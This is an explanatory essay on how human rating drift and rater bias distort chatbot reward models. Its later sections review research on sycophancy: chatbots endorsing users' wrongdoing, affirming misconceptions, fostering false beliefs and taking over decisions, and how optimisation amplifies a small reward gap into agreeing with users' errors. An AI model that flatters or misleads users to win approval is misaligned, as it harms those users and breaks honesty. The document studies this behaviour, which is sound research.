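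*Rating drift* is any change over time in the rating a rater gives to answers of the same quality. In the threshold model, lowering all of a rater's thresholds by one unit has the same effect on their ratings as raising every latent score by one unit. A rater whose thresholds are one unit below the tenant's gives ordinary answers an average rating of 4.2, an average the tenant gives only to clearly better answers. A reward model fitted with the same thresholds for every rater can't separate a rater's leniency from the quality of the answers.

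### How leniency becomes a reward for length

Suppose people rate two batches of 1,000 answers, all equally good regardless of length. In the first batch, 800 answers are short. The developer then updates the chatbot, and in the second batch, 800 are long. Meanwhile, the raters become more lenient and their thresholds fall by about half a unit, which raises the average rating from 3.2 to 3.7.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
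|---|---|---|
| First batch | 3.2 (800 ratings) | 3.2 (200 ratings) |
| Second batch | 3.7 (200 ratings) | 3.7 (800 ratings) |
| Both batches pooled | 3.3 | 3.6 |

A regression on the pooled ratings estimates that long answers score 0.3 points higher than short ones, although they scored no higher in either batch. A million more ratings in the same proportions would only make that estimate more precise. A chatbot optimised with this regression as its reward would learn to write longer answers.

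The mistake arises only because leniency and length changed together. If both batches had had the same share of long answers, the drift would have raised the averages for short and long answers equally. Shuffling the two batches together before anyone rated them would also have prevented the mistake, but developers often can't wait for the second batch, because they need ratings of one version of a chatbot to train the next.

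### What each correction repairs

Developers can correct the ratings afterwards, or collect them differently. The options don't all work in this example.

| Correction | Apparent value of length | Can it show whether the second batch is better on average? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 points | No, because leniency looks like improvement |
| An offset for each rater | 0.3 points | No, for the same reason |
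| An offset for each batch | 0 | No, because the offset absorbs any improvement |
| Anchor items in both batches | 0 | Yes |
| Comparisons within each batch | 0 | No |

A rater offset is a number the model learns for each person to represent how far they rate above or below everyone else. It would solve the problem if the developer had hired more lenient people for the second batch. Here the same people rated both batches and all drifted together, so a single offset per person doesn't correct the drift.

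A batch offset removes the credit for length, because the model compares long answers only with short ones from the same batch. But if the first batch had contained only short answers and the second only long ones, no offset could have separated the effect of length from the effect of more lenient rating.

*Anchor items* are answers that raters score again in every batch. Their quality doesn't change, so any change in their average rating must come from the raters. With the tenant's thresholds, about 250 anchor ratings per batch would measure the average drift with a standard error of 0.1 points. If each rater scored only 20 anchors per batch, the standard error for each rater would be 0.36 points, which is too large to reliably detect a drift of half a point. Raters may also recognise an anchor and repeat their earlier rating, which would hide the drift.

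Moving the thresholds in the model corrects for measured drift better than subtracting half a point from every rating. The same shift in thresholds raises the average for an excellent answer, two units above ordinary, only from 4.8 to 4.9, because its ratings are already near the top of the scale. Subtracting half a point would lower that average to 4.4 and make the answer look worse than it did before the drift.

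Comparisons avoid the problem because a rater who has become more lenient is equally lenient towards both answers. To find out whether the second batch is better than the first, the developer would also need raters to compare some answers from one batch with answers from the other.

### Borrowing from examination marking

Educational testing faced this problem long before AI developers did, since an exam grade shouldn't depend on which examiner marked it. A standard tool is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which Linacre introduced in 1989. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to ratings of summaries by people and, separately, by language models:

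$$\log \frac{P(\text{rating} = c+1)}{P(\text{rating} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of scoring well on aspect $d$ of the summary, and $\tau_c$ the threshold between ratings $c$ and $c+1$. If one rater is a unit more severe than another, the more severe rater's odds of giving the same summary a 4 rather than a 3 are lower by a factor of 2.7.

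Raters' severity can be separated from the quality of what they score only if raters overlap. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) sets out the conditions for raters who score batches of sessions with AI agents. When two raters score the same batch, the difference between their scores measures how much they differ in severity, provided that sessions are assigned to them at random. The change in quality between two batches can be estimated from the scores of a rater who scored both, if that rater's severity stayed the same. If overlaps like these connect all the raters and batches, the model can estimate every difference in severity between raters and in quality between batches.

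If every rater's severity changes together, the change looks the same in these data as a real change in quality. The paper checked whether the gap between its two main raters changed from batch to batch, but this could only partly test whether severity was constant, because the gap stays the same if both raters grow lenient at the same rate.

The basic model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) relax this by letting a rater's ability to tell good from bad change smoothly over a session, as it might with practice or fatigue. They also add a term for anchoring, which lets a rater's bias towards one item depend on the quality of the item just before it. The strength of this effect differs between raters. Estimating it requires recording the order in which each person rated the items.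 Showing the items in random order at least stops the effect from favouring one type of answer.

Researchers disagree about how far to extend the model. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the basic version to judgements of hate speech, follows a stricter tradition in which the data must fit the model. In that tradition, a poor fit is a sign of a problem with the questions, the raters or the concept being measured, and adding parameters could hide the problem. The extended version is more attractive to a developer who only wants better predictions, but it could treat a real disagreement about what counts as a good answer as a quirk of individual raters.

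### When no simple offset fits

An offset assumes that one person's scale is just another's shifted up or down. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider raters who can distort the scale in any way that keeps the order. For example, one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might mean the same as another's 0.1 and 0.9. They also cite John Langford, who tried to adjust for differences between reviewers at a 2012 machine-learning conference and found that it generally did harm. One likely reason is that each reviewer scores too few papers to give a reliable estimate of their scale.

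Wang and Shah prove that reviewers' scores hold useful information beyond the order in which each reviewer ranks the papers, though people often conclude that only the order is worth keeping. Their result holds even when two reviewers score one paper each and so give no order.

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. A coin toss decides who reviews which paper. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.9 and the other scores 0.1, so the better paper has the higher score. If the strict reviewer gets it, it scores 0.3 and the other scores 0.7, so the worse paper has the higher score. Choosing the paper with the higher score is therefore right half the time, no better than guessing.

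However, the gap is 0.8 when the higher score is right and only 0.4 when it is wrong. This isn't a coincidence. Both reviewers prefer the better paper, so any gap in the wrong direction must be smaller than the gap they would produce if they swapped papers. Wang and Shah's method uses this by choosing the paper with the higher score with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)\right)$$

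where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores and $w$ is any function that rises with the gap, such as $x/(1+x)$. In the example, this finds the better paper 72% of the time with one assignment and 36% with the other, or 54% overall. The method beats guessing for every possible distortion, and no fixed rule without a random element can do that.

An advantage of 4 percentage points is modest, and a developer who knows something about the raters could do much better. The guarantee also depends on assigning the papers by coin toss. If the strict reviewer always got the better paper, the method would be right only 36% of the time. The guarantee fails in the batch example for a similar reason, because length determined which answers went to the more lenient raters.

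### How much people's ratings move

People who rate the same thing twice often give different ratings, even when their standards haven't changed. With fixed thresholds and the usual noise, the tenant would give an ordinary answer the same rating twice only 24% of the time. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated film trailers several times. Only 35% always gave the same rating, about half used two different categories, and 15% used three or more. According to the paper, a recommender system could beat a rival in one round of ratings and lose to it in the next. When people re-rate whole films, the typical difference between their two ratings (the root mean square) has ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 points.

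AI preference data contain similar inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted scores at least 15 points apart as conflicting. The typical annotator in PRISM, a widely used dataset, gave conflicting scores to more than half of these pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. The prompts were not identical, so some of the gaps may reflect real differences between them. These figures also don't separate drift from random inconsistency.

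Drift is easier to see when ratings are dated. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, analysed more than 100 million star ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Koren ignored individual taste and predicted later ratings from earlier ones using only general tendencies, such as how generously a customer rated and how popular a film was. The table shows how the error fell as the model allowed more of these tendencies to change over time.

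| What the model allows to change | Prediction error, in stars (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.980 |
| The popularity of each film | 0.977 |
| Also the generosity of each customer, gradually | 0.973 |
| Also the generosity of each customer, from day to day | 0.961 |
| Also how widely each customer spreads their ratings | 0.956 |

Allowing for day-to-day offsets helped much more than allowing for gradual drift. A customer's ratings on a given day tended to cluster around a single value, which might reflect their mood or the influence of one rating on the next. But members of a household often shared an account, so some of the apparent changes in standards probably came from a different person giving the ratings.

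The average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6 in early 2004. New customers with more generous habits can't explain this, because the ratings of earlier customers rose too. Koren split the predictions into general tendencies and the match between each film and the customer's taste. From 2004 the match improved steadily, as we would expect if Netflix was getting better at recommending. The general tendencies also rose, but in a single jump. This suggests that the whole scale shifted, perhaps because Netflix had changed its description of five stars from something like "superb movie" to "loved it", though Koren had no direct evidence of such a change.

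When Koren gave old ratings less weight to deal with drift, predictions were worst with the fastest discounting and best with none. Old ratings still contained useful information about which films appeal to the same people, so it was better to keep them and model the change in standards. This may apply only partly to chatbots, because an old version's answers can be unlike anything the current version writes.

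Drift within a session shows up in image labelling, where every image has a correct answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from 2,571 crowd workers, who each labelled 200 images in sequence and were right 94.9% of the time on average. One worker improved over the first few images, was almost perfect for most of the session, then got worse in the second half before partly recovering. Another worker's accuracy changed abruptly. The researchers picked these workers because their accuracy drifted, so the examples don't show how common such changes are. The examples also concern mistakes about facts, and a tired rater could make more mistakes without becoming more lenient.

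Few studies have directly measured drift in chatbot ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift as a common source of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits, which work well with anchor items. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that long periods of stressful work could shift what annotators reward, but presents this as a hypothesis to test and reports no measured effect. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who label harmful content rather than people who compare chatbot answers.

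The paper's statistical argument doesn't depend on stress being the cause. If the whole workforce is under strain for months, their ratings can shift together, and averaging doesn't remove that shared bias. Shared conditions also make annotators' errors similar, so each extra person adds less information. If any two annotators' errors have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 annotators is only as precise as averaging about 9 independent ones. Checking agreement won't expose the problem, because a shared shift can leave agreement intact or even increase it.

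Testing for this would require records that developers seldom publish. Public datasets often include timestamps and sometimes identify annotators, but usually leave out breaks, workload and what annotators had seen earlier.

### Standards that rise with the learner

People may also judge an output against what they have come to expect. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking online participants to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of its behaviour.

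Participants then watched three walks and gave feedback after every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). On the first two walks, a bad dog went straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback participants gave on the first step of that walk, because the step was the same for every dog.

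| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants mostly rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Feedback for the bad dog differed significantly from feedback for each of the others, but the difference between the alright and good dogs was not significant. The alright dog's score was negative even though it had only repeated what it did before.

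MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an *advantage*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation (not the latent score, as before) and $a$ is the action. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes $a$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward if it follows $\pi$ from the start. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for actions better than the agent's usual ones. As the agent learns to choose a good action every time, that action's advantage falls to zero, which would explain why trainers gradually stop praising an action the agent has learned.

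A program that takes feedback as a fixed measure of quality could treat this silence as evidence that the behaviour is no longer good. MacGlashan and colleagues tested such a method on a real robot and found that it could unlearn what it had been taught. Their own method, COACH, uses each piece of feedback directly to make the action it refers to more or less likely. If the feedback is an advantage, this leads to a policy that no small change can improve. They used COACH to teach a robot five behaviours.

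COACH works because it uses each judgement while the policy that prompted it is still current. Developers who pool ratings from several versions of a chatbot lose this benefit. Suppose citing the relevant law makes an answer one unit better, and the share of answers that cite it rises from 20% to 80% between two batches of the same size, raising average quality by 0.6 units. If raters' thresholds rise by the same amount, a regression on the pooled latent scores, measured from those moving thresholds, estimates a citation's value at 0.64 units instead of 1. Rising standards therefore take away credit that the feature deserves, whereas growing leniency in the earlier example gave undeserved credit to a feature that had become more common.

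A batch offset would restore the full unit. Comparisons within each batch would too, because $V^\pi(s)$ cancels when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. R4 partly allows for such changes. Kharyal and colleagues merge the lowest rating classes as the agent improves, and cite research showing that people adjust their internal standards over time.

It isn't clear how strongly this affects chatbot ratings. The dog's trainers knew how it had behaved before and were trying to teach it, while a paid annotator may not know which version of a model wrote an answer. Written guidelines may also help keep standards steady.

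### Corrupted labels and drift that depends on content

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how well their ordered logit model works with faulty grades. They corrupted some or all of the seven-level grades in HelpSteer2, either by moving them one level or by replacing them with random ones, and trained a Llama reward model on the result. The table shows the average score on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%.

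| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level did no harm, while random labels did more damage as their share grew. Each label moved up or down with equal probability, so the errors had no consistent direction, although Afsharrad and colleagues call them systematic and conclude that the learned thresholds absorb such errors. The moves also never reversed a preference, since "A is slightly better" could become a tie or "A is better", but not "B is slightly better". By contrast, a random label favours the wrong answer three times in seven.

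Learned thresholds can correct for some consistent errors. If every annotator exaggerates by writing "better" where they should write "slightly better", the model can move its thresholds to match, because the exaggeration affects all comparisons alike.

The thresholds can't correct an error that depends on what the answers contain. Suppose that as annotators tire, they start to favour the longer of two answers by one level, so that ties become "the longer answer is slightly better". The thresholds apply equally to short and long answers, so the model can fit these labels only by giving longer answers a higher reward. If "slightly better" covers reward differences from 0.5 to 1.5, the best fit gives the longer of two equally good answers a reward that is higher by 1. When a chatbot is strongly optimised for this reward, that difference is enough to make it choose the longer answer almost every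 time.

Neither offsets for raters and batches nor comparisons within a batch remove this error, because it helps the longer answer and not the other. A developer could detect the change by asking annotators to judge the same pairs again at intervals, including some in which the longer answer is no better. But this would reveal only changes in their judgements, not a preference for long answers that they had from the start.

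## Do people rate answers that please them above answers that serve them?

Ratings alone can't reveal a bias that raters have had from the start, because each rating reflects both the underlying preference and the bias. To measure the bias, researchers need a standard outside the ratings, such as whether an answer is true, what uninvolved people think of it, or how things went for the person who followed it.

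### What annotators' choices reward

Much of this research concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to affirm or flatter the user at the expense of truth or sound judgement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its roots in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train chatbots. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, for example which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to what the user believed. They then predicted the annotators' choices from these labels:

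$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if there is no difference. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much annotators favour the feature. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in reward split into 23 parts. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

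The strongest features changed an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of annotators' choices, though not always the best. Truthful answers also had an advantage. A win rate of 56% corresponds to a reward lead of only 0.24, so annotators gave only a modest edge to answers that agreed with the user, all else being equal.

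Some of that edge isn't bias, because the feature covers preferences as well as beliefs. A vegan recipe for a user who had asked for one would count as a match. But GPT-4 must have mislabelled some pairs, and the statistical method pulls weak effects towards zero. Both would tend to make the estimates too small.

### When a chatbot takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used other people's verdicts as their standard. They gave 11 chatbots, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, descriptions of actions that users had taken or were considering. They counted how often the replies endorsed the action, excluding replies that took no clear side.

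On general requests for advice, people endorsed 39% of the actions and the chatbots endorsed 48% more. Another 2,000 posts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against all these writers, but the chatbots sided with them in 51% of cases. The chatbots also endorsed 47% of actions in a set that included lying and forging a signature. The paper's headline figure, that chatbots affirm users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of these three numbers. If so, the 48% is a difference in percentage points, and the chatbots endorsed about 87% of the actions in the first set.

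The news site The Decoder describes one of the cases, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit posts, without knowing that the community had judged them wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an affirming or disapproving chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how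 much an affirming reply changed their answers on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
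| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the affirming replies higher on every measure. Those replies also made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Participants gave a reply lower ratings when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

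The difference in quality ratings is moderate. For the real conflicts, the reported confidence interval implies that ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If we drew one rating at random from each group, the affirming chatbot would have the higher rating about 59% of the time.

The imagined conflicts give clearer evidence of bias, because there the higher-rated reply contradicted the consensus of uninvolved people. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was right, so some participants may have deserved the support they got.

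Because the experiments had no neutral replies, part of the gap may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for affirmation. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read "neutral" replies as mild approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did build a neutral chatbot, using a second pass to remove affirming language. In their study, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either this chatbot or an affirming one. After one conversation, the affirming chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that some of the apparent harm of affirmation in the table may be a benefit of disapproval.

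The experiments show which replies people rate highly, but not what happens to a model trained on those ratings, because Cheng and colleagues didn't train one. They write that optimising for user satisfaction has probably already pushed chatbots towards appeasement, which fits their results but is a conjecture.

### Thumbs up in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI model classified each conversation by its potential to "disempower" the user in three ways. Claude might leave the user with false beliefs, for example by agreeing that colleagues were conspiring against them. It might make moral judgements for the user, such as declaring a partner toxic, or take over personal decisions, for instance by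 scripting messages to an ex-partner. The classifier also looked for signs of actual harm, such as expressions of regret.

| Type of harm | Thumbs-up rate when there was a moderate or severe risk | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements handed over | Above average | Below average |
| Decisions handed over | Above average | Below average |

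The pattern for risky conversations was similar across topics, so it doesn't arise just because people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about software.

In its summary of the research, Anthropic contrasts how users see these conversations in the moment with how they see them afterwards. The table suggests such a reversal, but its two columns cover different conversations, and no user rated the same one twice. The low ratings in the second column are also partly due to how that column is defined, since people who say they regret taking a chatbot's advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

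The row for false beliefs is harder to explain away. These users had apparently come to believe something untrue, and sometimes acted on it, yet they approved of the conversation. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. A second rating later would not help unless they had learned the truth by then.

The data have other limits. Users choose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covers the whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The worst cases are also rare, so a developer who looked only at the average rating would be unlikely to notice them. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to create false beliefs.

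### Three sources of bias

One source of bias is that people enjoy agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

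In another of their experiments, the 391 participants rated the affirming chatbot well above the neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but about the same for practical information. People could evidently tell comfort from information when the researchers asked about each separately, but a single overall rating combines the two.

People's liking for agreement may level off. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first still gave correct answers 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions, 45% for a mildly sycophantic version and 9%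 for a strongly sycophantic one.

On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. One likely reason is that the default was already very agreeable. On three benchmarks, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, whereas a neutral model would average 50%.

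These ratings don't show that people preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy test was separate and the policy questions had no correct answers. The instructions may have changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed. Tone probably doesn't fully explain the ratings, though. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warmer style had almost no effect on ratings, and Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same instructions about tone.

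Ratings are also biased because raters often can't check an answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. For each, they produced one answer that corrected the user and explained why, and another that agreed with the user. To make the second as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd-workers then compared the two answers without internet access.

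The crowd-workers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The false answer flattered a user's beliefs rather than the crowd-workers' own, although some of them may have shared the misconception. The result therefore mainly shows how easily a good argument for a falsehood can persuade a non-expert.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time across all misconceptions, and to a correction with an explanation 45% of the time on the hardest ones. Part of that difference is reasonable, since a bare correction doesn't help the user understand the mistake.

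Finally, people usually rate an answer before its effects appear. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters that the researchers chose because uncritical support could do harm. Participants with an affirming chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful, and felt better afterwards, than those with a neutral one. Over the three weeks, however, they reported lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The effect is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure only as exploratory. But if it is real, participants could not have taken it into account when they rated an early session.

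A benefit can also fade after people have rated it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which chatbots that sought a relationship with the user improved people's mood more than chatbots that avoided one. The improvement shrank over repeated sessions and didn't lead to better long-term wellbeing. The problem is older than chatbots, and *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on recommender systems, cites research in which many people reported watching more television than they endorsed in retrospect.

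None of these studies compared ratings of the same answer before and after its consequences were known. To test this directly, researchers could ask people to rate a piece of advice when they received it and again after they had acted on it and seen the result. If the second ratings were lower for flattering advice but not for other advice, that would be much stronger evidence than the Claude data.

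### When a pleasing answer is the right one

A person may want comfort, and an answer that gives it may deserve its high rating. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied about 144,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation valued its affirmation, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Others found the praise irritating or stopped trusting the answers. About 10% of the discussion expressed each view, by a rough count of positive and negative words. People who post about the subject may not be typical users, but their disagreement is a good reason not to treat every preference for affirmation as a mistake.

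The definition of underlying preference allows for this, because a person who knows the facts and has time to think can still endorse being comforted. Suppose the tenant already knows that her lease lets the landlord deduct the cost of repainting. She has accepted the loss and wants sympathy. If she gives a kind answer a 5, her rating contains no error, even if the answer tells her nothing new. The same is true if she prefers a kind explanation of her lease to an equally accurate but curt one.

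Her rating is an error if her approval depends on a mistake she would want corrected, as with the answer that wrongly promised her the whole deposit. In Noshin and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's praise convinced one Reddit user that a project would succeed. The user lost all motivation to continue after realising that the praise was flattery. A thumbs up for that praise would have been a mistake by the user's own standards.

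The experiments give evidence of both kinds of approval. The people who chose Ibrahim and colleagues' affirming chatbot mostly said they felt understood, which may be what they wanted. But Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who knowingly chose comfort over an impartial opinion would have no reason to call the answer objective.

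Researchers can also mistake their own values for the user's. A participant who becomes less willing to apologise might still not want to apologise after hearing the other side, and a Reddit community can misjudge a conflict from a short post. Sharma, McCain and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings in their data could reflect a robust human desire to defer to others. Like following a doctor's advice, handing a decision to a chatbot is not in itself a mistake.

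## When does optimising against ratings favour pleasing the rater?

The rating biases measured so far are mostly modest. For instance, matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to only about 56%. Shapira and colleagues explain how training can turn such a slight preference into a strong habit of agreeing with people's mistakes, and when it has the opposite effect.

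### How training reweights answers

Recall that the best policy for a given reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, and then rescales. Let $g$ be any feature of an answer that we want to track, for example 1 if the answer agrees with a user's mistake and 0 if it corrects it. After training, the average of $g$ is the average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$ over the starting policy's answers, divided by the average of $e^{\beta r}$. Subtracting the starting average of $g$ leaves a covariance:

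$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

Training therefore makes a behaviour more common exactly when answers that show it tend to have above-average weight. It exploits any link between agreement and reward among the chatbot's existing answers, but doesn't create that link.

For a yes-or-no feature, the rule is simpler in terms of odds. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the average weight of agreeing answers divided by the average weight of corrections. If optimisation is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the share of agreeing answers changes by about

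$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where $p$ is the starting share. The term in brackets is the *mean reward gap*. If it is positive, weak optimisation increases agreement. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a chatbot that almost never accepts a user's mistake, so such a chatbot changes little at first.

Suppose that before training, 20% of a chatbot's answers agree with a user's error and the other 80% correct it. Every agreeing answer earns 4.2 stars, every correction earns 4.0, and the reward model has learned these values. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2\beta}$, where $\beta$ is how strongly training favours higher reward. At $\beta = 5$, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so 40% of answers agree with the error, and at $\beta = 15$ the share is 83%.

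To see how this harms the users, suppose that if they knew the facts and had time to judge, they would give the agreeing answers only 3 stars and still give the corrections 4. Bias then accounts for 1.2 of the 4.2 stars that the agreeing answers get.

| $\beta$ | Answers that agree with the error | Average rating | Average rating users would endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.04 | 3.80 |
| 5 | 40% | 4.08 | 3.60 |
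| 15 | 83% | 4.17 | 3.17 |

A developer watching the average rating would see a small, steady improvement.

We can find a more general condition by letting $g$ be the underlying preference $u$ and the reward be $u + b$, where $b$ is the bias. Under weak optimisation, the average of $u$ changes by about $\beta\,[\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Cov}(u,b)]$. If flattery is equally common in good and bad answers, the covariance is zero and training makes the answers both better and more flattering. Training makes answers worse when the more flattering answers tend to be worse and the bias is large enough for the negative covariance to outweigh the variance in quality.

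Best-of-N works similarly but uses the ranks of the scores instead of their sizes. If $U$ is the share of starting answers that score no higher than a given answer, then keeping the best of $N$ draws multiplies that answer's probability by $N U^{N-1}$. The change in agreement is $N$ times the covariance between agreement and $U^{N-1}$. In the star example, the chatbot agrees with the user whenever at least one of the draws does, which happens 59% of the time with 4 draws and 97% with 16. A gap of a hundredth of a star would give the same percentages. Real scores overlap, though, which weakens the effect. If the scores of agreeing and non-agreeing answers each followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of one star, and the gap between their averages were the one in the original example, 16 draws would raise agreement only to about 26%.

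### Rare answers with very high scores

The mean gap is a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak. As $\beta$ grows, the highest-scoring answers get more of the weight, and a few of them can matter more than the difference in averages. Shapira and colleagues prove with a small example that this can reverse the direction of the change. The table shows two such reversals, again starting from 20% agreement. In each case, one group's scores vary, with 5% of its answers earning 5 stars and the rest 3.95.

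| $\beta$ | Agreement if all agreeing answers earn 4.2 and corrections vary, averaging 4.0 | Agreement if all corrections earn 4.2 and agreeing answers vary, averaging 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 8% | 43% |
| 15 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

In the middle column, a few excellent corrections are enough to make the chatbot honest. The last column is more worrying, because a developer could miss the problem. Comparing the average ratings would lead them to expect agreement to fall, and a trial run with weak optimisation would show it falling. But stronger optimisation would teach the chatbot to imitate the few agreeing answers that people love.

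### Tracing the gap back to raters

To find out how raters create a reward gap, Shapira and colleagues look at *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. Their mixed-pair statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correction preferred})}\right]$$

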